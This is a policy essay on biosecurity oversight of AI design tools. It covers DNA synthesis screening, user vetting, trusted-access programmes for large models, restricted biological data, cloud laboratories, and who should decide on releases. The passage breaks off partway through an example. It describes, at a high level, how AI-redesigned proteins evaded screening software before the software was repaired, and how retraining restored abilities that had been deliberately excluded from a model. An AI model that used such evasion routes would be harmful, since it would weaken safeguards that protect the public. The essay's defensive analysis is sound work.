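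*Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian, 2026) lists the funder Sentinel Bio's targets for 2030. More than 80% of suppliers should screen orders and customers, and 90% should recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If 80% of suppliers screen and catch 90% of dangerous orders, a malicious customer who picks a supplier at random would succeed 28% of the time. If suppliers refuse suspicious orders without reporting them, and the customer tries up to three suppliers, the chance of success rises to about 63%. If the first refusal leads to a report and the police act on it, the chance stays at 28%. Reporting therefore matters about as much as the quality of the screening software, and the federal policy is right to require it.

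Sentinel Bio also aims to keep criminals unsure which suppliers would let their orders through. Public lists of compliant suppliers help honest laboratories choose where to buy, but they make it harder to keep criminals unsure.

### The letter to Congress

A group of scientists and technology executives had asked for a broader rule. GEN's *Open Letter* (2026) reports that two American think tanks, the Institute for Progress and the Foundation for American Innovation, organised the appeal and published it on 3 June. The signatories asked Congress to make screening compulsory for all suppliers of synthetic DNA and for makers of the machines that produce it. They also wanted suppliers to record orders, so that investigators could trace a threat that screening had missed.

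FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) has an unusually mixed group of signatories. They include the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI, as well as Endy, Esvelt and David Baker, who directs the Institute for Protein Design. Executives of several DNA makers also signed, as did Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist best known for criticising exaggerated claims about AI. They could agree partly because the letter does not depend on a particular view of AI. It concedes that the evidence about present-day danger is "genuinely mixed" and bases much of its case on concerns that biologists have had for decades.

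The screening law would also place little burden on most of the signatories. Twist Bioscience already screens, so it would mainly impose the same expense on the company's cheaper rivals. The AI companies were asking for a duty on another industry, and the letter contains no promise about their own models. These interests don't make the request wrong. Chemical companies also had commercial reasons for supporting inspections, and those reasons kept them involved. But the screening law would address only one of the steps between an AI model and a weapon.

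Mandatory screening might favour large suppliers that can afford it. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) lists regulatory capture, in which an industry bends rules to its own advantage, as a risk. *Competitive Compliance* (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026) counters that many firms compete in this market, that cheap screening tools exist, and that regulators can tailor the requirements to different kinds of business. This is plausible if the cheap tools can pass NIST's tests.

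Bills in the House and Senate were still pending in mid-November. Both will lapse when a new Congress begins in January 2027 unless the current one passes them first. NTI wants the sponsors to merge them into one bill that covers every supplier.

### A weakness that designers and screeners repaired together

Screening software works best on sequences that resemble those on a list of harmful ones. Protein design tools can propose versions of a protein that differ considerably in sequence from the original. In 2023, a team led by Bruce Wittmann and Eric Horvitz at Microsoft began to study whether screening software would miss such versions of harmful proteins. The team worked only on computers and made none of the proteins.

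Researchers reported in Science in October 2025 that the screening programs they tested missed many of more than 70,000 redesigned versions of 72 proteins of concern. Before publishing, they worked with the people who write and use those programs, including DNA suppliers, to improve the software. The improved software flagged about 97% of the versions that seemed most likely to still function.

This is close to how security researchers handle a software flaw. It worked because a handful of organisations write most of the screening software, so the team knew whom to tell, an advantage the drug designers of 2021 lacked. The protein designers could find the weakness, but they needed the suppliers' own biologists to judge which repairs would overwhelm a supplier with false alarms.

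The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science vets requests for the study's sensitive data and sorts the files into tiers by their potential for misuse. An endowment pays for the service.

In a laboratory follow-up, *Experimental evaluation of AI-driven protein design risks using safe biological proxies*, researchers used harmless proteins as stand-ins and found that the design models in common use in early 2024 could not reliably rewrite a protein so that it both kept working and escaped detection. This makes the original finding less worrying, but only for tools that are now nearly three years old. Monrad and his co-authors, who fund screening, wrote in November 2026 that advances in DNA assembly and AI agents had already made some current screening inadequate, and that they would give screening a lower priority if it stopped being robust.

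### Vouching for users

If software cannot reliably tell whether a new protein is dangerous, the company hosting a design tool might do better to ask who is using it. *Know Your Scientist* (Feldman, Feldman and Anton, 2026) sets out a scheme based on this idea, modelled on the rules that require banks to verify their customers' identities and watch for suspicious transactions.

A researcher would apply for access through a university, company or other research institution, which would confirm their identity and purpose. The tool's host would decide which institutions to trust, with stricter standards for more dangerous tools. Software would then compare the user's designs with known pathogens and harmful functions, and the host would watch over time for activity that did not fit the declared purpose. For example, a scientist developing an influenza vaccine would have a good explanation for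 designs that resemble viral proteins, but someone who had claimed to be studying mitochondria, the structures that supply cells with energy, would not. A person, rather than a program, would decide whether to suspend an account.

Specialists have a larger role in this scheme than in most proposals. Biosafety officers and department heads already know which projects their colleagues are running, while a host that sees only protein sequences does not. An institution that vouched carelessly for its researchers could lose access for all its staff, so it would have a reason to check their work properly. Hosts could adopt the scheme without waiting for a law.

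But institutions employ dangerous people too. The FBI concluded that the anthrax letters of 2001 came from Bruce Ivins, a scientist at a US Army laboratory. He died before trial, and a later scientific review found that the laboratory evidence alone could not settle the question. If the FBI was right, the sender would easily have passed any check of his employer and credentials. Only the later stages of the scheme, which involve monitoring what people do, would have had much chance of catching someone like him.

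Checks that all rely on the same evidence can fail together. Suppose a tool's host, a DNA supplier and a laboratory each stop half of all malicious customers. If their checks are independent, one such customer in eight gets past all three. But if all three rely on the same university's approval, anyone who has fooled the university gets past them all. A supplier should therefore examine the order itself even when a trusted institution has approved the buyer.

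Feldman and colleagues want hosts to share lists of people and institutions that have lost access. This would stop a banned user from moving to another host's website. But one mistaken entry could then cut a scientist off from every major tool, so the hosts would need to offer a quick appeal.

Hosted retrosynthesis tools could use a similar scheme, and the OPCW's advisers have already suggested that vendors manage those tools more actively. Chemists would have to do some of the preparatory work, because universities that run biosafety committees often have no equivalent for chemical weapons risks, and a three-person chemistry company has no outside body to vouch for it.

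### Trusted access to general-purpose models

The companies behind the largest models have moved towards similar arrangements. A virologist who asks ordinary questions about her work can trigger the same refusal as a would-be attacker, and a security researcher who asks for a working exploit is making the same request a criminal would. Refusing both requests protects the public but slows the people who develop defences.

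When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it announced a special access programme that let vetted life science institutions use a less restricted version. In February 2026 it began Trusted Access for Cyber, which gives security professionals fewer refusals if they verify their identity. Anthropic went further that April by withholding its Claude Mythos Preview model from the public. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave the model to selected technology companies and maintainers of important software so that they could find and repair flaws before attackers had tools as capable. Anthropic later made this kind of distinction part of its normal product range with Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1.

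Early access helps defenders more in computer security than in biology. A maintainer who repairs a widely used program can send the repair to millions of computers within days, and attackers can no longer use the flaw against anyone who has installed it. A biologist who learns of a new threat may need months or years to develop a vaccine. So a few months' lead over attackers may be enough for programmers, but virologists would need restrictions to last much longer.

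An AI company can also check what a security researcher is entitled to do more easily than it can check a biologist's purpose. The security researcher can show that she maintains a program, or that its owner has asked her to attack it. Whether a biologist's purpose is good depends on what she does next in the laboratory, which her institution can see but the AI company cannot. This is a reason to combine trusted access with the vouching that Feldman and colleagues propose.

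Specialists can help a company decide which questions its model should answer only for vetted users. Virologists, for example, know which refused questions come up every week in vaccine research and which would rarely arise outside a weapons project. At present the company usually decides both what to restrict and who gets access. A developer that wants to sell its model has a motive to vet users loosely, while one that is nervous about publicity may admit only large, famous organisations. An outside panel that reviewed a sample of accepted and rejected applications would catch either tendency.

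### Leaving out dangerous data

Developers can also try to keep a model from learning dangerous material, so that they don't need to vet users. The Evo 2 team excluded viruses that infect humans and other eukaryotes, a group that includes animals, plants and fungi, from the training data. In the team's tests, the model performed poorly on these viruses, as intended.

A user retrained the published model on some of the excluded virus data. Researchers including Jaspreet Pannu then tested this kind of retraining and found that it restored some of the missing ability. Excluding the data also makes the model less useful to honest users, such as people who study crop diseases or design vaccines.

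Retraining needs data, so Pannu, Doni Bloomfield and colleagues proposed in Science in February 2026 that laboratories and databases control the data itself, sorting it into five "Biosecurity Data Levels". Nearly all biological data would stay open. The highest levels would apply to a small amount that could teach a model how changes to a virus affect dangerous traits, such as how easily it spreads. Researchers would work with that data under strict controls. The proposal is a more definite version of the levels that some participants in the 2025 Asilomar meeting had called for.

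Sorting biological data into access levels requires biologists. A computer scientist looking at two tables of viral mutations could not tell, without an explanation of the columns, that one records which mutants glow under a microscope and the other records which ones escape antibodies. The levels would help most with data from unpublished experiments, because no authority can recall files that laboratories around the world have already copied.

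Biologists also have some experience with restricted data. GISAID, the database that many countries used to share coronavirus sequences, requires users to register and accept conditions. Countries shared data through it that they might otherwise have withheld, but some scientists have complained that GISAID suspended their access without a clear explanation. Any new system of access levels would need better procedures for suspending users.

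Many of chemistry's best reaction records are in commercial databases, whose owners can already restrict what models customers train on them. But journals and patents have published chemical recipes for well over a century, and chemists have nothing as developed as the biologists' five levels.

### Chemicals and remote laboratories

Biology and chemistry differ most at the point of sale. A DNA supplier can read the ordered sequence and work out what the customer will have, but an order for solvent or salt does not show what the customer will make, because these chemicals could end up in almost anything. Chemical suppliers therefore have no full equivalent of DNA screening, and a list of dangerous products would not provide one.

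A patchwork of rules controls access to dangerous chemicals. Governments control the chemicals listed in the Chemical Weapons Convention, and exporters need licences for many others. In many countries, sellers of chemicals used to make illegal drugs must know who their customers are. European Union rules require businesses to report suspicious purchases of certain explosive ingredients within 24 hours. Coverage is uneven and can shrink. In July 2023, the US Congress let the main federal programme for securing high-risk chemical sites lapse.

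A chemist working for a supplier can still notice suspicious orders that a list would miss, such as a bakery buying a reagent that no bakery needs, or a set of purchases that only makes sense as part of one synthesis. Companies that make molecules to order are best placed to notice them, because customers send the structure of the finished product, much as DNA customers send a sequence, and a chemist has to study it to work out how to make the molecule. A rule requiring these companies to check structures and customers would be the closest chemistry could come to DNA synthesis screening.

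The operator of a cloud laboratory knows more about a customer's work than any supplier does, because it receives the instructions for the whole experiment. It also knows who is paying and controls the machines. An experienced chemist or biologist on its staff could read an unusual protocol before it runs and ask what it is for. However, the operator may not know what is in a tube a customer sends, and a customer could split the work into harmless-looking parts and send them to different laboratories. Checking each job alone would miss this, so operators would need a way to compare suspicious jobs without exposing clients' trade secrets.

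Governments have written few rules specifically for these laboratories, and the new American policy on DNA does not supply the missing ones. DJ Kleinbaum, a co-founder of Emerald Cloud Lab, signed the June letter, but the letter was about DNA. Sentinel Bio has recently begun a programme on automated laboratories and contract research companies, which run experiments for paying clients. Monrad and colleagues also want better ways to report signs of misuse to the police. It would be much easier to set common rules now, while there are few such laboratories, than after hundreds have opened with different software and practices.

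### Open weights

A host's checks on users do not restrict people who run a model on their own computers. Feldman and colleagues list RFdiffusion, a protein design program, among the tools whose hosts could vet users, but anyone can also download it. Vetting would therefore mostly inconvenience people who find the download too much trouble, and would not stop a determined attacker.

That objection is decisive against relying on user checks for tools already in circulation, so most of the protection against their misuse has to come from controls on materials. The objection is much weaker for unreleased tools and for the largest general-purpose models, which few people have the hardware to run.

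Hidden marks in AI-designed proteins might help DNA suppliers a little. Google DeepMind has developed a prototype, SynthID Bio, that adds such a mark without impairing the protein's function. NTI's *Innovation Enables Responsibility* presents it as a way to give suppliers more confidence in what they ship. A supplier who found the mark could infer that the design came from a tool with safeguards, but could conclude very little from its absence, since natural proteins have no mark and an attacker would choose a tool that does not add one.

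### Researchers without a sponsor

Feldman and colleagues argue that people with no institution and no advanced research under way have little reason to use the most powerful design tools on their own. This is probably right for tools that can design whole genomes, but it is less convincing for ordinary protein design, where users include startup founders, retired scientists and volunteers who write free software. The scheme allows an institution to sponsor an outsider, but a cautious university will tend to refuse because it would take the blame for any problems and gain almost nothing from success.

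Researchers in poorer countries face a similar problem for different reasons. A host in California may never have heard of a good university in Malawi, and that university may not have the oversight committee the host expects. Some of the lists that Feldman and colleagues would use to exclude people also serve other purposes. The US Commerce Department's Entity List, for example, includes several Chinese universities, largely because of concerns about military technology. A plant biologist at one of them could lose access to a protein tool for reasons unrelated to biological weapons.

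Learned societies could fill part of this gap by vouching for members who have no suitable employer. A national academy or chemical society often knows scientists whom no American company could assess. It would need money for the checks and some protection from blame when it had acted carefully. Most societies have never done such work, but it would give them a more practical role than writing another code of ethics. Hosts could also switch off the riskiest functions and offer the remaining ones in tiers that need no sponsor.

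### Different rules in different countries

A customer turned away by suppliers in one country can try suppliers in another. In its proposal for a Biotech Act, the European Commission complains that EU countries have different screening rules or none at all. The Commission put the proposal forward on 16 December 2025, according to Amand-Eeckhout's *European biotech act* (2026). It was still at its first reading in the European Parliament in June 2026, according to BILL's *European Biotech Act*.

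The same thing can happen within a country. *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, in The Scientist, praises California for acting but warns that customers can easily get around a patchwork of state laws. The signatories of the June letter also wanted one national standard but encouraged states to act in the meantime.

A treaty could take a decade, but Hopkins suggests that access to the American market may spread screening sooner. A supplier in Asia or Europe that wants orders from federally funded American laboratories will now have to meet the American standard, and once it has bought the software and trained the staff, it may find it simpler to screen all its customers. This would reach the big exporters, but it would give small suppliers that sell only to private customers at home no reason to change.

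## Should specialists have the authority to decide?

US or EU policymakers writing a screening rule must decide how strict to make it. They need to hear from biologists, who can work out which orders the rule would catch. But the case for giving biologists the final say is weaker than the case for consulting them.

### Estimating a risk and accepting it

Suppose the developers of a biological design tool want to publish its weights. A panel of biologists estimates that the tool would lead to medicines that save ten lives a year, but would also add one in a million to the yearly chance of an epidemic that kills five million people. On average, the tool would save ten lives a year and cause five deaths, so someone who only counts lives would publish it.

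Someone else could accept every number and still refuse. An epidemic on that scale might wreck whole countries, which a count of deaths leaves out. The people who would bear the risk also never agreed to it, and many of them would never get the medicines. Biologists can estimate the one-in-a-million chance better than most people, though nobody does it well. But knowing biology doesn't help anyone choose between these two views.

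However, facts and values do not separate cleanly. The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that scientists must decide whether the evidence is strong enough before they accept a hypothesis, and that the strength required depends on how bad a mistake would be. A toxicologist who calls a model safe after 200 tests makes this kind of judgement. She could instead report what the tests found and how much they might have missed, and let whoever is accountable for the decision judge whether the model is safe.

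Specialists also influence which harms people discuss. Ford School of Public Policy's *Viewing Asilomar from the Global South* (2025) summarises an argument by Shobita Parthasarathy, who studies science policy, that the 1975 Asilomar meeting encouraged scientists to treat physical risks as the main concern. When genetically modified crops arrived, some governments in the Global South contested their patents, and some countries imposed bans or moratoria. The Cartagena Protocol, a treaty on living modified organisms, lets countries consider social and economic effects, which *Risk appropriate science based innovation regulations* calls "nonscience factors". If that label is right, scientists have no special authority over these factors.

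Whether specialists should have the authority to decide also depends on whether they are restricting themselves or other people. The biologists who paused their own experiments in 1974 did not need a public mandate, because anyone may decline to do an experiment. Resuming the work was different, because an escaped organism could have infected people nearby. A panel that can block other people's tools also needs authority from outside the panel, because patients and researchers lose the benefits of the tools it blocks.

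### The German dispute

In 2014, two sets of German advisers proposed different ways to oversee biological research that someone could misuse. The German Ethics Council, which advises the parliament and government, wanted a law defining such research and requiring scientists to consult a national commission about it. Several of its members wanted a federal authority that could approve or refuse projects. The German Research Foundation, a major funder, and the National Academy of Sciences wanted research institutions to write their own rules and set up their own committees. In 2016 they suggested that existing medical ethics committees could review this research too.

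*The dual use of research ethics committees* (Salloch, 2018) examines that suggestion using the sociology of professions. Sociologists distinguish a profession from other occupations partly by its code of ethics and its right to police its own members. The public grants that right because members have knowledge outsiders lack, and it trusts them to use that knowledge for their clients and society.

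Salloch argues that this bargain does not apply to biosecurity. A professional code governs the profession's members, while most of the feared misuse would come from outsiders who exploit published results. A profession's right to regulate itself also extends only as far as its members' expertise. A German ethics committee usually includes three clinicians, someone qualified to serve as a judge and a medical ethicist. They can follow the biology but are not experts on terrorism or biological warfare, and Salloch doubts that security agencies could easily share secret information with them. Scientists are also under pressure to publish new results, which gives them a reason to let research go ahead.

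She would have the law govern high-risk research, but would still give scientists a large role in teaching and in advising colleagues who see a danger in their own work. By March 2018 some German institutions had created new committees, others had extended existing ones, and others had no plans to do either. The evidence of how any committee had handled a worrying project was only anecdotal.

Her argument applies even more strongly to AI tools for chemistry, because most chemists and programmers are not subject to disciplinary bodies like those that can punish German doctors.

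A defender of the academies could reply that Salloch compares real committees with an ideal state. She identifies what the committees lack, but does not establish that a national commission would judge better. The commission would recruit its biologists from the same small community, and they would have the same careers to protect. A ministry could supply the missing security knowledge by lending each committee an official with a security clearance. Local committees can also question a team before its work starts and change their questions when the technology changes, whereas a legal definition may stay in force for years after it stops making sense.

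This reply is convincing about competence but not about interests. Adding a security official does not change who benefits when a project goes ahead, or give local residents any way to remove the people who approved it. It also does nothing if an institution decides not to have a committee.

### Researchers' own doubts

Some researchers think self-governance is unavoidable without thinking it is good. For *Global Catastrophic Risk and the Drivers of Scientist Attitudes Towards Policy*, Nathan and Hyams (2022) interviewed 15 researchers and technologists for 30 to 80 minutes each. About half worked on AI and half on biotechnology, four-fifths were in the United States, and more than a third were at the top of their field. The interviewers asked how well catastrophic risks were being governed and what might improve their governance, then looked for themes across the transcripts.

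One AI expert described the tension between giving control to people with expertise and putting "the foxes in charge of the chicken coop." A leading biologist said that his field did not desperately want to govern itself but "can't get anyone else to govern us." Another interviewee said self-government was the only option because only people at the cutting edge understand the policy questions well enough.

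But many of them found those questions unattractive. One senior AI researcher said he would rather not think about policy because he found it boring and distressing. Nathan and Hyams call this an engineering mindset, in which curiosity about how things work leaves little curiosity about how to govern them.

The interviewees often saw dangers more readily in a neighbouring field than in their own. For example, someone familiar with the norms around DNA synthesis was "amazed" to find none in protein design. Nathan and Hyams call this "Collingridge misalignment". The people who could change a technology early tend to disregard their influence, while those who take an interest in its risks work in neighbouring fields and have little influence over it. This suggests that including people from an adjacent field would be an easy way to improve any review panel. They know enough to ask awkward questions,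 and their own work does not depend on the answers.

Interviewees hardly mentioned the people a technology might harm. The main exception was a scientist who worked for the European Commission. One interviewee, when asked whether such people might help govern the technology, liked the idea but struggled to imagine how it could work.

Fifteen people found through contacts and referrals cannot represent two fields, and those who agree to a long interview about governance probably care about it more than most. Several described their colleagues as indifferent. That may be true, or they may have liked to see themselves as exceptions. The interviews also took place before ChatGPT's release, so the AI researchers' attitudes may have changed since.

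### The statement against self-regulation

Outsiders put the objection much more bluntly during the Asilomar anniversary summit in February 2025. GMWatch's *Civil society groups warn new Asilomar conference* (2025) reports that 49 organisations, including GMWatch, and 41 individuals had signed a statement rejecting the summit as a way to decide how to regulate biotechnology. The next day, Bioscience Resource Project's *Global Civil Society* put the number of groups above 50. The signatories included Via Campesina, an international peasants' movement; the Tanzania Organic Agriculture Movement; and MASIPAG, a farmers' network in the Philippines.

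The signatories called the summit a closed-door event with screened participants, aimed at people who stood to gain from biotechnology. They wanted governments to regulate the field in the interests of society as a whole, using the precautionary principle (roughly, that serious dangers justify caution even when they are uncertain). They said the regulators would need political authority, financial independence and clearly defined responsibilities.

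Campaigners had made similar demands in 2012, when a coalition of 111 groups published principles for overseeing synthetic biology. Friends of the Earth's *New declaration calls for precautionary oversight for synthetic biology* (2012) included the view that self-regulation by the industry "simply won't work". In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had helped to create gene-edited babies. *Civil society statement re gene editing of humans* (2018) pointed out that an international summit had said in 2015 that nobody should do this without broad agreement in society. A Chinese court later sent He to prison. The case is good evidence for critics of self-regulation, because scientists had stated their norm clearly but it took a state to punish the man who broke it.

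The summit's organisers do not appear to have answered the 2025 statement directly, so their defence has to be inferred from what else they said and did around it. In his opening speech, Luis Campos acknowledged the charge that the 1975 meeting was elitist. Another organiser, Drew Endy, said in Michigan Public's *50 years after a seminal conference, big questions about biotechnology remain* (2025) that they had deliberately brought in younger people from all over the world. The organisers also said that their funders had no direct influence on the summit's design or aims.

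The organisers also invited some critics. Stevens and Newman (2025), who both sit on the board of a group that signed the statement, concede this in *Asilomar déjà vu?* but say that the organisers turned away at least one critic who was a practising scientist. Naomi Kosmehl of Save Our Seeds, which campaigns on genetic engineering, attended on a grant and then published a scathing account. So the organisers screened participants but did not exclude everyone who disagreed with them. Endy had himself complained about a closed meeting at Harvard in 2016, where about 150 people discussed building a human genome from scratch, according to Center for Genetics and Society's *Behind Closed Doors*.

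The signatories are also unelected and have commitments of their own. Many campaign against genetically modified crops, and some of the harms they cite are disputed. Major scientific reviews have not found that approved genetically modified crops are more dangerous to eat than conventional ones. But the demand for an accountable regulator does not depend on those examples, and some specialists share part of it. Michael Imperiale of the University of Michigan, who helped lead the summit's work on AI, told the same broadcaster that getting the experts in a room was appropriate in 1975. He now believes researchers should not be the only ones with a say.

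Making Science Public's *Asilomar 1975 and 2025* (2026) makes a different criticism, that the 2025 entreaties give a regulator no promise to make binding. In 1975 the scientists made a promise about their own conduct, which the National Institutes of Health (NIH) could turn into rules, whereas the entreaties are requests for other people to act. This criticism somewhat underrates the entreaties, since a government can adopt a good recommendation even if its authors have promised nothing. Still, the organisers avoided claiming to speak for biology partly by producing texts that commit no biologist to anything.

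### Careers, patents and secrecy

Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, who helped invent the recombinant DNA technique, signed the 1974 letter calling for a pause. They applied for a patent on the technique the same year, as Cernea Clark notes, and in 1976 Boyer co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech. They may have been sincere about the pause, which held up their own research, but they had a financial interest in how soon other people could use the technique. Anyone weighing their advice would have wanted to know that.

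Specialists can also have an interest in keeping regulators away. Stevens and Newman quote David Baltimore, an organiser of the 1975 Asilomar meeting, who described it in 1974 as a way of "avoiding governmental responses" that would constrain researchers too much. In a later talk, *Asilomar*, Baltimore (2017) called the meeting a landmark in the social responsibility of scientists. Both descriptions can be true, just as the American chemists who lobbied against the Geneva Protocol may have believed their own arguments.

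A specialist's conflict of interest is easy to calculate when she owns shares. If releasing a tool raises a company's value by $10 million, a scientist who owns 2% of the company gains $200,000. She bears the same tiny part of any added danger as everyone else. Even if she is honest, she has a much stronger reason than her neighbours to find the evidence of safety convincing.

Public funding can have a similar effect. *The new "Spirit of Asilomar"* (Kosmehl, 2025) recounts that someone at the summit proposed refusing money from the US military's research agency because of the risk of dual use. People laughed politely, and one replied that they would then have no projects left. *Spineless. Again* (Wain-Hobson) quotes a report in *Science* in which Paul Friedrichs, a former White House official, urged participants to highlight the promise of their technologies because the government was cutting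 research budgets. His advice was understandable because their laboratories were in danger, but it is a poor basis for an impartial account of risk.

All these pressures favour going ahead. But a company that wants to keep a model secret has an incentive to exaggerate its dangers, since safety sounds like a better reason than holding off competitors. Most of the protein designers who answered the Rosetta Commons survey doubted developers' stated reasons for restricting tools. Outsiders cannot correct for bias by assuming that specialists always understate danger, because an adviser paid by the company might overstate it.

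Conflicts of interest do less damage in advice than in decisions, because other specialists can check the evidence presented by an adviser with a financial stake, but may have nothing to check when that person casts a deciding vote. A review body could therefore hear from a tool's developers at length, publish their financial interests and exclude them from the vote. In a small field, this may exclude nearly everyone who understands the tool, so some votes would have to go to people from outside the field.

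### Whose specialists?

The specialists who are consulted are rarely representative of their field. African scientists had no part in the 1975 meeting, according to ISAAA AfriCenter, a group that promotes agricultural biotechnology. The 2025 summit drew people from 25 countries, but Kosmehl writes that most had trained and worked in American biotechnology, and that participants from the Global South had not helped to organise the working groups. This matters because the people who set the agenda usually decide a good deal before the other participants arrive.

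Inviting more delegates would help, but no single delegate can represent a whole continent. In Africa, for example, ISAAA AfriCenter wants wider participation to build confidence in biotechnology, while the Tanzanian organic farmers signed the statement against the summit.

Seniority also matters, because the students and junior researchers who write much of the software, and often know best what it can do, depend on senior colleagues for references and jobs. The summit's organisers reserved 60 places for "next-generation leaders", so younger people could have a voice without waiting for a professor to send them.

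Employers limit what specialists can say. An industrial chemist may know why a synthesis fails at scale but be barred from explaining it by a confidentiality agreement. A university chemist can speak more freely but may never have run a factory. Government scientists sometimes see intelligence that they cannot share with either.

A narrow panel is less accurate as well as less fair. If five people each judge a yes-or-no question correctly 80% of the time, and make their mistakes independently, a majority of them will be right about 94% of the time. If they all trained in similar laboratories and make the same mistakes, the majority will be right only 80% of the time, no more often than any one member alone.

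### Who else could decide?

A state regulator with its own scientists can demand documents, inspect premises and fine a company that refuses, which no learned society can do. It can see secret intelligence, and voters can eventually punish the politicians in charge of it. But it has trouble keeping good staff. One researcher whom Nathan and Hyams interviewed described technical experts leaving Washington for better-paid research jobs in California. Alexander Capron, who attended the 1975 Asilomar meeting, recalls that lawyers there warned the biologists that if they did not take the lead, less well-informed people would.

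Regulators can also be too cautious, because the public will blame them for an attack but may never hear of a medicine they prevented. Miller (2019), in *Tales of Woe*, blames dysfunctional regulation for destroying entire sectors of biotechnology. Miller is a former US drug regulator and a long-standing opponent of special rules for genetic engineering, so his account is partisan, but regulators do have this incentive to be overcautious. A specialist community is more likely to notice the lost research, since its members were hoping to do it.

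Citizens' panels are better suited to deciding how much risk to accept. At the 1976 hearing that led to the citizens' review in Cambridge, Massachusetts, a protester's sign read "No recombination without representation!" Rice University's *From recombinant DNA to AI* credits the panel's guidelines with helping to make the city a global centre of biotechnology.

A modern panel could choose its members by lottery. Global Assembly's *How we will select the participants* describes recruiting candidates in the street and at their doors, then holding a second draw to make the final group match the world's population in age, gender, geography, education and attitude to climate change. The careers of people chosen this way would not depend on a tool. But the group would rely on whichever specialists brief it, could not easily be given secret information, and would take far too long to assemble for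 every new model. It would be better suited to setting general limits for others to apply, such as how strong the evidence of safety must be before anyone publishes the weights of a high-risk tool.

AI developers can act quickly when they decide alone. They know their systems, hold the records of use and can switch off a hosted model within minutes, while a chemical society might take weeks to call a meeting. However, developers have the most money at stake and face competitors who may release first. They can hire chemists for the expertise they lack, but those chemists work for the company and cannot tell the public much without its permission.

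Mixed bodies try to combine these strengths. The NIH guidelines that grew out of Asilomar have long required each institution's biosafety committee to have at least five members, including at least two who are not affiliated with the institution. Outsiders can ask why a project is necessary, and specialists can explain when a worry is unfounded. Mixed bodies decide more slowly than a single group would, and each group can blame the others for mistakes.

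The voting rule matters as much as the membership. On a committee of five with two outsiders, the three insiders can win every vote. If approval also requires at least one outsider's vote, the insiders have to persuade someone who does not share their interests. The outsiders could then block a useful project out of ignorance, so the committee should have to publish its reasons and let applicants appeal.

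## How could decisions about one chemical AI tool be shared?

Even for a single product, it can make sense to give chemists a veto over one decision and only an advisory role in another. In an invented example, a company of 20 people plans to sell a retrosynthesis tool linked to a cloud laboratory that a second firm runs. A customer draws a molecule, the tool proposes a way to make it, and the laboratory makes a small sample and mails it to the customer. The company hopes for 100,000 registered users, mostly drug and materials chemists. It has asked a national chemical society to find five chemists for a panel, and must decide how much power to give them.

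The link to the laboratory makes the tool riskier. The OPCW's advisers pointed out that someone using such a combination might never handle ingredients or equipment, so authorities that monitor purchases would see only part of the activity. But Brockmann, Héau and Maletta (2025), in *Cloud Labs and Other New Actors in the Biotechnology Ecosystem*, expect misuse to be confined mainly to developing and testing a weapon. Someone could hide a small amount of a toxic substance among other products, but a large batch would be more likely to attract attention. Customers still need some laboratory experience to plan an experiment and foresee where it might fail.

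### Choosing the training data

The company wants to train its model on millions of published reactions, and must decide whether to remove those used to make nerve agents and similar molecules. A chemist can identify the relevant records and say who would be affected by removing them. Pesticide makers, for example, use much of the same phosphorus chemistry. She would also warn the company not to rely on the treaty's list of controlled chemicals. The OPCW's advisers noted that thousands of chemicals related to known warfare agents might be about as lethal but fall outside current controls. They suggested that the OPCW itself use retrosynthesis software to look for routes that start from uncontrolled ingredients.

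She cannot tell from the records whether the model would work out the missing reactions anyway. The programmers have to find out by training versions of the model with and without those reactions.

The company should decide which data to train the model on after consulting the panel, because it can still retrain the model before release and it bears the cost. If the two shared the decision, the panel could insist on removing the nerve agent records and keeping the pesticide ones. That would be safer if the company were careless, but it would slow down a choice that the company can correct later. Giving the panel a veto would be worse, because it could reject one data set after another without knowing whether any of them produced a dangerous model.

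### Agreeing on the tests

High scores on standard tests would not show whether the tool is dangerous. In *Large language models transform organic synthesis from reaction prediction to automation*, Kumar, Kumar and Lagun (2026) report that ReactionT5, a model trained on a public reaction database, scored 71.0% on retrosynthesis. They caution that such scores can reflect how well a model has learned common past reactions, and don't establish that it can handle new ones or that its routes will work in a laboratory.

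The company also has to test the planner and the laboratory together. Kumar and colleagues describe Chemma, a chemistry language model that researchers combined with software for choosing experiments. Working with chemists, it found suitable conditions for a previously unreported reaction within 15 experimental runs, and the chemists isolated 67% of the possible product. A planner that proposes a mediocre route may therefore become much more useful once it can revise the route using laboratory results.

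The panel's chemists can choose harmless target molecules that are about as hard to make as dangerous ones, and judge how close a beginner gets to making them with the system's help. Security researchers would have to test whether someone can break into a vetted customer's account. Neither group has special authority to decide how much extra risk the public should accept. A government regulator should set that limit, and until one does, the company will set it for the public.

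Within that limit, the company and the panel should share this decision by agreeing in writing, before the first test, what they will measure and what result would stop the launch. A company that only consulted the panel could decide after a bad result that the pass mark had been too strict. If the panel had a veto over the test plan, it might be nervous enough to keep asking for one more test until the company ran out of money. A deadline for the panel's objections would prevent most of this delay.

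### Server or download?

The company's largest prospective customer, a drug maker, will not send secret molecules to someone else's server, so it wants to download the tool. This is a good reason, but the company could not recall a leaked copy.

Chemists can judge how much better the tool is than freely available software, and therefore whether keeping it on a server would protect anyone, but they cannot judge whether the company would survive without its largest customer.

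The company should decide how to run the hosted version, but the panel of chemists should have a veto over releasing the tool for download, because the company can still release it later but can't recall it once people have downloaded it. The company can grant this veto by contract. Since the contract would restrict only the company, this avoids much of the objection that nobody elected the chemists. The veto should lapse after a year unless the panel renews it and gives its reasons. Otherwise it might outlast the danger of releasing the tool, for example if equally good free tools appeared.

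If the company only consulted the panel, it would probably give the drug maker, its largest customer, what it wanted. If the company and the panel shared the decision, they might find a compromise, such as a copy that runs only on the drug maker's own machines and keeps records the company can inspect. The threat of a veto would also give the company a reason to propose that compromise.

### Checking 100,000 users

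Suppose that 10 of the 100,000 users are malicious, and an automated check flags 99% of them and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. The check would flag about 1,010 people, of whom about 10 are malicious. A skilled reviewer who spends half an hour on each would need about 505 hours, more than a quarter of a working year.

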